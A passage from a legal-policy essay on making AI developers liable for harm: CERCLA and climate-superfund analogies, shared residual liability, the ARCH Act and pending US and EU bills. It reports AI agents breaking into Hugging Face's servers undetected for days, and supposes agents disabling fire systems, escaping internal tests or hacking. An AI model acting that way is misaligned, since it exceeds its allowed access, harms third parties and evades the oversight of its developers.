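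Danahy concluded that such a fragmented decision gave companies little help against CERCLA, and later rulings support her. *State Climate Superfunds* (Rothschild, 2026) found that every court to consider the question had held that CERCLA's retroactive liability satisfies due process, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. Judges reason that cleaning up waste is a legitimate purpose and that it is rational to charge the companies that created the problem and profited from it. Eastern, by contrast, had to pay for retirees' general health care, whether or not mining had made them ill. Some courts also ask whether the bill is severely disproportionate to what the company contributed to the problem, and whether the company could reasonably have expected regulation.

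A developer that released a model in 2025 would struggle to show that liability was a surprise, because developers had publicly warned about misuse and negligence law already applied to them. A federal law that made the developer pay for pumps its own model had burnt out would therefore probably survive a constitutional challenge. The law would be more vulnerable if it made the developer pay for harm from another company's earlier release. In *Usery*, the justices remarked that a death unrelated to an operator's conduct could hardly count as a cost of its business. Retroactive punitive damages would be riskier still, because the Court warned in *Landgraf* that they would raise a serious constitutional question. Some state constitutions, including those of Ohio and Texas, also restrict retroactive laws directly.

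### Climate superfund laws in court

In 2024 Vermont and New York extended the Superfund idea to climate change. Their laws require the largest fossil fuel companies to help pay for local projects such as flood defences, in proportion to the companies' past greenhouse gas emissions. New York set the total at $75 billion over 25 years. Its law covers companies responsible for more than a billion tons of emissions between 2000 and 2024, counting fuel extracted and refined anywhere in the world.

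Rothschild explains that Vermont counts emissions from 1995, when a United Nations panel of scientists reported a discernible human influence on the climate. No state has proposed counting emissions from before the 1990s, even though CERCLA has no such limit. She argues that a law is fairer and more likely to satisfy due process if it starts counting after the danger was widely known. An AI law could likewise cover only releases made after developers had publicly warned about the kind of harm at issue.

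Two federal judges have since ruled against New York's law, but neither decision rested on its retroactivity. On 31 August, Judge Brenda Sannes found "very little daylight" between the law and an earlier tort suit by New York City that an appeals court had rejected (Leopold, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Federal Court Blocks New York's $75 Billion Climate Superfund Act*). She held that the federal Clean Air Act bars states from imposing liability for out-of-state emissions, and that demands on foreign producers would interfere with foreign affairs. State officials had only begun to work out which companies would pay (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*). On 23 September, a second judge, Kevin Castel, permanently blocked enforcement on the same two grounds (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*).

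Vermont's law was still before a federal court in early September. The state argued at a March hearing that it was using its ordinary powers to raise money and protect its residents, not regulating emissions (Insurance Journal's *Vermont Defends Its Climate Superfund Law Against Trump Administration Lawsuit* (2026)). The U.S. Supreme Court had scheduled argument for 5 October in *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, on whether federal law blocks state tort claims over climate change. Law360's *High Court Case Looms Over State Climate Superfund Fights* reports that experts think the Supreme Court's decision could matter more than the New York rulings.

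These rulings are only partly relevant to AI. Congress has passed no general AI law comparable to the Clean Air Act, so a state AI law would not face the same conflict with federal law today. Congress could create that conflict by regulating developers nationally. A state that billed Chinese developers for releases around the world might also face the foreign-affairs objection. A federal law would avoid both problems.

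### An AI Superfund

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, wants states to use Vermont's law as a model for AI. In *Building an AI Superfund* (2024), he proposes that developers and large companies that adopt AI should repay some of what governments spend on the problems AI causes. If cyberattacks increased and a meaningful fraction came from advances in AI, developers would pay part of the public cost of recovery. Companies whose use of AI caused the most unemployment would help pay for retraining and support.

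This would help where victims can't prove which model caused an injury, because the state would only have to work out each company's share of a general problem. Frazier thinks the shares may be easier to determine than people assume, since a handful of companies dominate the market. He admits that the scheme depends on assigning costs fairly and accurately, which he calls "a big if".

Under the climate laws, a company's share of emissions is a reasonable measure of its share of the harm, because a ton of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it. AI has no equivalent unit. Suppose a state spends an extra $200 million recovering from cyberattacks and traces 10 percent of that to AI. If it divided the $20 million among developers by number of users, a developer with 40 percent of users would owe $8 million, even if its safeguards had stopped nearly every attacker. It could not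 reduce that bill by adding safeguards, only by losing customers. A small developer might owe nothing, even if attackers had used its open-weight model to do most of the damage.

Frazier also hopes that the threat of having to pay would persuade companies to hold back dangerous models and adopt AI more gradually. That could happen only if a state passed the law before companies made those decisions, and then the law would not need to be retroactive. The proposal for unemployment is also difficult to justify because replacing workers with machines is not normally a legal wrong and can benefit customers through lower prices. A state could use a tax to fund support for displaced workers without having to decide which company caused each job loss.

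### Making rivals cover an insolvent developer

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a different kind of shared liability, for future catastrophes. If a frontier developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, which make insurers help pay the claims of an insurer that fails.

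Suppose one of five developers causes a $200 billion catastrophe and can pay only $50 billion. Under Friedman's rule, the other four would have to pay the remaining $150 billion, or $37.5 billion each if they were equally risky, even if they had done nothing wrong and had no connection to the catastrophe. Under joint and several liability, a company pays for others only if it is itself legally responsible for the harm.

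Victims would receive more money, and Friedman also claims, more ambitiously, that developers would start to monitor one another. They might agree on safety standards, pay for outside audits or set up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done. They would also have more reason to share safety tools, because a tool's inventor would benefit whenever it made a rival safer. Agreements could also ease the pressure to race, because a developer that slowed down to test its model would know its rivals were doing the same.

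Free riding would weaken this incentive. Suppose the catastrophe has a 0.5 percent chance, and the other four developers could reduce that to 0.3 percent by spending $100 million on monitoring. This would save them $300 million in expected payments, or $75 million each. None of them would spend $100 million alone to save $75 million. All four would gain by contributing $25 million each, but each would do better still if the other three paid. Four companies that deal with each other constantly can probably enforce an agreement to split the bill, but forty would find it much harder.

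Monitoring would also require a lot of access. OpenAI needed nine days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a rival reading public documents would have had little chance of finding out. Developers will not want competitors inspecting their unreleased models. They could hire a neutral inspector instead, but a reckless developer could refuse to cooperate unless the law required it to.

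The rule would also create a conflict of interest. After a catastrophe, the whole industry would save money if the victims lost in court. The experts best able to explain what went wrong often work for rival developers, which would have a reason to help the defence. Friedman accepts that his rule would achieve little if courts rarely held developers liable.

Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle. American courts judge many agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition. Friedman expects genuine safety agreements to pass, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. The exemption would need limits. Sharing test results or a method for detecting attacks does little harm to competition, but an agreement to delay new models could also keep prices high, and strict joint standards could keep out newcomers. A regulator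 could approve agreements that pose these risks to competition case by case.

Careful developers might pay too much. Friedman would divide the residual cost among companies by riskiness, but his suggested measures, which are computing power, model parameters and AI revenue, mostly reflect size. A developer that spent $500 million on better safeguards would owe as much as an equally large rival that spent nothing on them. Developers would even have a reason to prefer a smaller model over a larger, safer one. Independent inspectors could measure safeguards directly, but, like insurers, they would lack evidence about rare catastrophes.

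The rule could also make the developer that causes the harm less careful, depending on when its rivals start to pay. In Friedman's simplest version, they pay only after that developer has used up all its own money. But he worries that bankruptcy could destroy useful safety research or leave a company's technology to less careful buyers, so he also considers a fixed threshold above which rivals would pay. In Ramakrishnan's example of a $200 billion catastrophe, a strictly liable developer with $50 billion to lose would choose the comprehensive safety regime. If its rivals paid for everything above $20 billion, it would choose the cheaper advanced regime. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans, which would restore much of the incentive to be careful if the developer survived to repay them.

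The scheme would be harder to apply to developers abroad. Congress could require companies to join it before selling AI services in the United States, but that would not reach a foreign company that published its model's weights for anyone to download. If that model caused a catastrophe, Congress would have to choose between leaving the victims unpaid and charging American developers for damage caused by a company they had no power to monitor. Charging them would also give investors a reason to prefer foreign developers.

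Shared residual liability therefore looks most promising for a few large developers that operate in the same country, know one another's work and could persuade each other to accept inspection. The group that created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations was larger, but its members could not move their reactors abroad.

### Polluted sites and AI harms

CERCLA dealt with dumps that already existed. In a 1980 House debate quoted in the Indiana ruling, Representative Al Gore explained that another law would regulate future dumping and that this bill addressed "the dumping that occurred in the past". The comparison with AI is weaker in several respects:

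| | Polluted site | AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the cause | Investigators can test the soil and sometimes identify drums or shipping records | A developer's logs can identify a hosted model, but a downloaded one may leave no record |
| Dividing the harm | Courts can sometimes use land area, time or volume of waste | Models differ too much for usage to measure each one's contribution |
| Persistence | Waste usually stays near the site until someone removes it | A developer can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall copied weights |
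| Number of parties | Often dozens, many of them minor | Few frontier developers, but many deployers and users |

Tracing was difficult at waste sites too, but investigators at the Picillo pig farm had a fixed place to search, and the companies whose waste they found there had clearly contributed to the pollution. Joint liability helps a victim who has identified one responsible company, which the victim of a cyberattack may not have done.

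Liability for some AI harms would be easier to divide than liability for harm from mixed chemicals. If one model planned and carried out an attack, only one developer would be involved, and the remaining dispute would be over the liability of the deployer and the user. Division is harder if an attacker used one model to find a flaw and another to write the worm, because either model alone might not have been enough. A court could hold both developers liable for the whole loss, as it might hold two factories liable for a poisoned well.

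The small number of developers should make disputes cheaper than they were under Superfund. That advantage would disappear if developers could bring contribution claims against every business that had deployed the model. Legislators could prevent this by exempting small deployers from the start.

Persistence matters most to the case for retroactive liability, because in 1980 the waste was already in the ground and somebody had to pay to remove it. CERCLA made companies pay retroactively only for clean-up. The Senate bill behind it would also have covered personal injury and property damage, but only from pollution after the law passed, and Congress dropped that coverage. A law that made AI developers compensate people injured by models released before it passed would go further than CERCLA did.

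AI has no comparable stock of old damage to repair. Most of the harm that worries advocates of liability has not happened yet, and much of it would come from models that developers still control or have not built. A law passed now could cover those models without being retroactive. The exception is open weights that have already been published. Nobody can remove those from circulation as a contractor removes waste from a dump, so retroactive liability would mainly decide who pays when somebody misuses them.

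## Bills that would change developers' liability

By December 2026 Congress had not passed any of the bills that would make frontier developers pay for harm regardless of fault, and no state appears to have enacted such a rule. Legislators had several proposals to choose from, most only a few months old. The European Union had gone further, with a revised law on defective products that applies from 9 December.

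| Proposal or law | Who could have to pay | For what harm | Would a careful developer still pay? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | Catastrophes only | Yes | Model bill for states |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm their AI agents cause | Yes | House discussion draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Unintended actions against third parties | Apparently yes | House discussion draft |
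| Hawley-Murphy bill | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking by agents | No | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers and deployers | Harm from AI products | Only on some claims | Introduced in the Senate |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, and importers of foreign products | Injury, and damage to consumers' property or data | Yes, if the product was defective | Applies from 9 December |

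### How the ARCH Act works

The most detailed of the strict proposals is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, which the group wrote in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. It declares frontier development abnormally dangerous, so no judge would have to decide whether AI resembles blasting. A frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of these:

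- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. Deployers, users, cloud providers and universities would not be liable under the Act, although they could still be liable under other laws. The Act would also cancel any contract term that requires a customer to cover the developer's liability under it.

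The Future of Life Institute gives its reasons in a two-page summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). One is that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care. That is a weak argument for strict liability, because a company that fails to take reasonable care is already negligent. A better argument is that victims cannot prove carelessness or a defect when only a few laboratories have the evidence. But those laboratories also have much of the evidence about causation, and the Act would not require developers to keep logs or hand them over.

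The Act covers only companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill prints this figure in brackets so that each state can change it. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the threshold. A model with half as many parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, would need about 6 × 10^25, which is below it.

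The institute's summary describes this threshold as applying to the model, but the bill applies it to the company. A developer that has done one training run of that size would also be liable for its smaller models if they were capable of causing a catastrophe, so it couldn't escape liability by copying a dangerous skill into a small model. But a company that has never done such a run would be exempt no matter how dangerous its model is, and better training methods will probably make dangerous models from exempt companies more common.

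### $900 million of damage

The ARCH Act would not apply if an AI agent that manages warehouses disabled their fire systems and fires then destroyed $900 million of property without killing anyone. The owners could still sue for negligence or a defective product, because the Act would not affect existing claims.

The Act's $1 billion threshold distorts developers' incentives. A safeguard that reduces the damage from $1.1 billion to $900 million prevents $200 million of harm but saves the developer $1.1 billion in strict liability. Reducing the damage further, to $100 million, prevents another $800 million of harm but saves the developer nothing more under the Act. A legislature could remove this jump in liability by making developers strictly liable only for the damage above $1 billion, but victims who couldn't prove fault would then recover less.

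If the agent had instead shut down a large city's water supply, the Act could apply even to damage far below $900 million, because it sets no minimum amount of damage for disrupting critical infrastructure. A small town's water company might not qualify as critical infrastructure, because the definition covers systems and assets whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the country or the state.

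The Act also counts deaths and injuries from all of a developer's models over twelve months, so it could cover harms that few people would call a catastrophe. Suppose 50 million people a year ask a model for medical advice, and one in 400,000 dies because of a wrong answer. The developer would be strictly liable for the resulting 125 deaths. A competitor with the same error rate and 10 million users would cause 25 deaths and owe nothing under the Act. Ramakrishnan's worry that strict liability would drive developers out of medicine therefore also applies to the ARCH Act, at least for the most popular models.

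Claiming would be difficult, though. A bereaved family would have to prove that the developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths that year. The Act gives the right to sue to a person "suffering catastrophic harm". One person can't suffer 100 deaths, so a judge would also have to read this phrase as covering each victim of a catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute's other model bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), would help the warehouse owners more. It lists factors for judging whether a model is defective, including how well humans can control it. Developers, distributors and deployers could all be jointly and severally liable, according to the institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The owners would still have to prove a defect.

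### A bioweapon made with open weights

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in 2028, and a start-up removes the safeguards to make a research tool. In 2031 a terrorist uses the modified version to design a pathogen that kills 300 people. The start-up is exempt because it is not a frontier developer, but the original developer is strictly liable for any "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophe within five years of the release, including one involving a modified version. It would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because developers themselves have warned about misuse.

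This is a major change from the common law, under which the developer could argue that it had only supplied something that others misused. But the families would still have to trace the attack to this model.

An attack in 2034 would come after the five years had passed. The families might then sue under the Act's general clause, which makes developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm from their models and has no time limit. A judge would probably reject the claim, because allowing it would leave the five-year clause with almost no effect. The bill should specify whether the general clause covers harm that occurs after the five years.

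If the five-year limit holds, a developer's strict liability for old open weights ends while its liability for a model it hosts continues, which adds to the incentive to release open weights. One reason for a limit is that insurers can price five years of exposure more easily than an indefinite period. An attacker in 2034 would probably have better models to choose from, but this is a weaker reason for a limit, because the old model's developer would not be liable if the attacker used one of those.

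The Act would take effect 90 days after a state passed it, and it has no clause on earlier releases. If the state passed it in 2030, the 2031 attack would fall within five years of the release, but the release would have come before the law. Courts usually presume that a law does not impose liability retroactively, so the families would probably lose their claim under the Act.

### A disaster bigger than the developer

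The ARCH Act would make all frontier developers in a model's "chain of development" jointly and severally liable for the damage it causes. The chain includes the company that trained the original model and any frontier developer that substantially improved it. If a developer trained its hosted model from scratch, nobody else is in the chain. If that model then caused $200 billion of damage and the developer could pay only $50 billion, the victims would be left with $150 billion of losses.

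Joint liability would help victims if one frontier developer had built its model on another's open weights. If the second company could pay $100 billion, the victims would collect $150 billion in total. The companies could then claim contribution from each other according to how much each had helped cause the harm.

The institute warns that no insurer could cover a catastrophe of this kind, yet the Act does not require developers to carry insurance, hold a minimum level of assets or pay into an industry fund. A state could make insurance compulsory, or require rival developers to cover any damages the liable developer cannot pay. Without a measure like these, the Act would be least effective against the largest disasters, which it is mainly meant to address.

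The bill handles subsidiaries better. A parent company counts as a frontier developer if it has day-to-day managerial authority over how a subsidiary develops, tests or releases its models. This would stop a developer from running a dangerous project through a shell company while keeping control. A parent that left those decisions to the subsidiary's managers would escape liability, much as parents have under Superfund since *Bestfoods*.

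### The bills in Congress

Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It proposes strict liability, so developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

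A week earlier Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed a bill on hacking by AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it would make both developers and operators liable in civil and criminal cases. Supporters argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported. But a developer would be liable only if it failed to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking abilities, a standard closer to negligence than to strict liability. The bill would still go further than the main federal hacking law, which usually requires intent.

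Two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed within about two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This appears to be strict liability, because it depends on what the model did and not on how careful the developer was.

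Besides changing liability, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release. This could prevent harms that nobody could pay for, but most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Any of these three proposals might have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, Hugging Face would have had to prove that OpenAI's limits on the agents were unreasonable, which would not have been very hard because OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards. Under the other two, which are strict liability proposals, it would mainly have had to prove that the agents caused the harm. The difference would matter more if an agent escaped from a developer that had taken every precaution experts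 recommend, because only the strict proposals would make that developer pay damages.

None of the three seems well suited to the bioweapon case. The terrorist's model did what he asked, so its action was not unintended from his point of view, and it may not have acted as an agent. The CLAIM and SAFE drafts deal mainly with models that misbehave, while the ARCH Act also covers people who misuse them.

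In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) supports new legislation. He told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". That is a fair description of accidents that reasonable care could not have prevented, but it is less accurate for the incidents in the summer of 2026, some of which plausibly involved carelessness.

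Hawley also sponsored an older, broader bill with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. Their AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists claims under the bill for a bad design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product and an unreasonably dangerous defect. Some of these depend on a failure to take reasonable care, so the bill mixes negligence with products liability. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, another Senate proposal from 2026 would go further, covering financial and reputational harm and making developers and deployers jointly and severally liable.

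Senate leaders were considering a milder approach in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care requiring developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The bill would also override state AI laws. If it passed in that form, it could cancel a state's ARCH Act and replace strict liability with a standard closer to negligence.

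The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, were defending existing law, which mostly requires proof of fault or a defect, although Bessent's words sound like strict liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) cites legal experts who doubted that existing law was strong enough and noted that few precedents settle whether the developer or the user should pay.

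### Disclosure laws and liability shields

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois deal mainly with disclosure and leave victims in much the same position as before. None of the three makes a developer strictly liable. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations, but the money does not go to people the model has hurt.

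These laws could still help a plaintiff. If a developer publishes a plan to test every model for hacking skills and then skips the test, its own plan is good evidence of negligence.

A federal draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have made similar rules national. Rep. Lori Trahan wrote it with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes its provisions for safety plans, incident reports, outside audits and fines. The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Developers would gain from a single set of rules, because fifty different ones are expensive to follow. How blocking state law affects victims depends on whether Congress gives them a federal claim in its place. Political support for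 blocking state laws may have weakened by December, since Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three leading House and Senate bills would override stronger state laws.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed shielding AI developers from some claims when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their systems. NBC News reported that developers would have to be transparent about their systems and would lose protection if they acted recklessly or wilfully. Lummis argued that professionals are ultimately responsible for the advice they give.

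The Lummis bill would take the opposite approach to the ARCH Act, which exempts the deployer and holds the developer liable. Her approach makes some sense where a doctor can spot an AI's wrong diagnosis, and it might keep developers in the medical market. But a developer could be careless without being reckless, for example by missing an error in its training data that no doctor could see. Existing law might make the developer pay for the resulting injuries, while the bill might leave the patient with only a claim against a doctor who did nothing wrong.

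### The European directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is much closer to ordinary products liability than to the ARCH Act. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A developer can also be liable as the maker of a component if another company builds the developer's model into a product. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or its effects, a court can presume them, and the manufacturer then has to disprove them.

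Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and they cannot claim for damage to property used solely for work. A European water company could therefore recover nothing for its pumps, although customers made ill by the attack might have a claim. The directive also gives manufacturers a defence, which member states can remove, if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could protect the developer from liability for many of the unpredictable failures that Weil wants strict liability to cover.

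| | ARCH Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies responsible | Joint and several, but only among frontier developers | Joint and several among all liable businesses |
| Earlier conduct | No express rule | Older products stay under the 1985 directive |
| Insurance | Not compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Time limit | Harm within five years of an open-weight release | Usually ten years after sale, or 25 for slow-developing injuries |

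The directive also applies only when a company has put a product on the market, so it would not cover an agent that escaped from an internal test. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law that might have helped, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier to prove. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

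### Competition with China

Opponents of new liability often argue that it would slow American developers and let Chinese ones catch up. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warned that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. By contrast, the sponsors' announcement, the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, describes the AI LEAD Act as a way to stop companies from rushing unsafe products to market while still allowing useful innovation.

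Liability would slow a developer more if its models are more dangerous. If a developer thinks it has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion catastrophe, strict liability has an expected cost of $10 million a year, which is trivial next to the cost of training. If it thinks the chance is 10 percent, the expected cost is $1 billion a year. That might well slow it down, but the country would not obviously gain from having such a dangerous model first. Where speed has real military value, the government could agree to cover the developer's losses on a particular project and leave the general rule in place.

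Moving a laboratory abroad would do little to protect an American developer from liability under the ARCH Act as written. The Act applies if the harm occurs in the state or if people there can use the model, wherever the company trained it. The same rule covers Chinese developers, but a court can collect only from a company with assets it can reach. A Chinese developer that publishes weights and owns nothing in the United States therefore faces little risk of having to pay damages.

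The ARCH Act's exemption for deployers gives the competition argument its best example. Suppose a bank can use an American model for $1.05 million a year, including $50,000 to cover the developer's expected liability, or run a Chinese open-weight model for $1 million. The Chinese model is equally dangerous, but its developer will never pay for the harm, and the bank is exempt as a deployer. If the bank switches to the Chinese model, it saves $50,000, the American developer loses a customer, and the public is no safer.

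A legislature could fix part of this by holding liable someone its courts can reach. The European directive makes an importer liable if the manufacturer is outside the EU, and a company that builds a foreign model into its own product can be liable as that product's manufacturer. The AI LEAD Act's table of contents lists a section on registering foreign AI systems, but registration alone would not provide money for victims. An American law could make a business take on the developer's liability if it chooses a model whose developer U.S. courts can't reach. The bank would then have to count the $50,000 whichever model it used. This would not stop a criminal from downloading the weights himself.
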